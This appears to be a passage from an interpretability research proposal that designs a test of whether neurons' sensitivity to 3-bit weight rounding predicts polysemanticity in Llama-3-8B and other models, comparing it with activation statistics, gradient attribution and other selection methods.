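In the search for polysemantic neurons, if a fragility profile raises the share of useful finds from 10% to 21.6%, it could use up to 54% of the total budget before random sampling did equally well. But suppose an activation statistic uses almost none of the budget and correlates with polysemanticity at 0.25. Its share of useful finds would be about 19.3%, and the profile could then use only about 11% of the budget before the statistic became the better choice.

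### A decisive test

A good test would start with neurons in the gate projection, whose outputs pass through SiLU separately. Researchers could take 100 active neurons from each layer of Llama-3-8B, 3,200 in all. After rotating the residual stream to reduce outliers, they would round the weights of one neuron at a time to 3 bits, leave the rest of the model intact, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. They would then silence the same neuron to measure its importance. With 128 samples of text, this would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly more than training the larger set of SAEs. That is feasible for a single study but too much computation for a routine guide.

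The polysemanticity score should come from different text and shouldn't use the size of the neuron's weights. Researchers could train several dictionaries with different seeds and average the effective number of features per neuron. Because every such measure has flaws, they should also group the texts that activate each neuron and check that both methods give similar results.

Researchers would also need a baseline from SAEs whose directions barely move during training. Shi and colleagues note that these can score almost as well as fully trained ones. If fragility correlated just as strongly with feature counts from such an SAE, the correlation wouldn't be evidence about learned features.

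The main comparison should be between neurons in the same layer, which removes the effect of depth. It should also control for:

- the overall size of the neuron's weights and its largest single weight
- the size of the weights that carry its output back to the residual stream
- how often it fires and how much its output varies
- the harm from silencing it

Some of these controls could hide a real effect. A neuron with more features will usually fire more often, so controlling for how often it fires removes part of the effect researchers want to detect. They should report the correlation with and without each control. With 3,200 neurons, the standard error would be about 0.02, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero.

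Researchers need to test the compression sensitivity of layers against feature density separately. Polysemanticity can arise without superposition, as Bereska and colleagues also note, so a positive result for neurons wouldn't settle the question for layers.

Researchers should settle every analysis choice on Llama-3-8B and then repeat the analysis unchanged on other models, including some whose fragile layers are elsewhere, such as Qwen1.5-7B. A correlation that appeared only in Llama-3-8B could easily reflect choices made while looking at its data.

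The last stage would compare six methods of choosing which parts of a new model to study: fragility, activation statistics, gradient attribution, probes, the fixed-depth rule and random sampling. Each would have the same budget, which would include the effort spent choosing. Analysts who didn't know which method had selected a part would then look for features and confirm each one by changing it and observing the model's behaviour. One round would count all confirmed features, and another only those that affected a chosen behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. A fragility profile would be worth using if it beat activation statistics and gradient attribution in at least one round, in models not used to design it.
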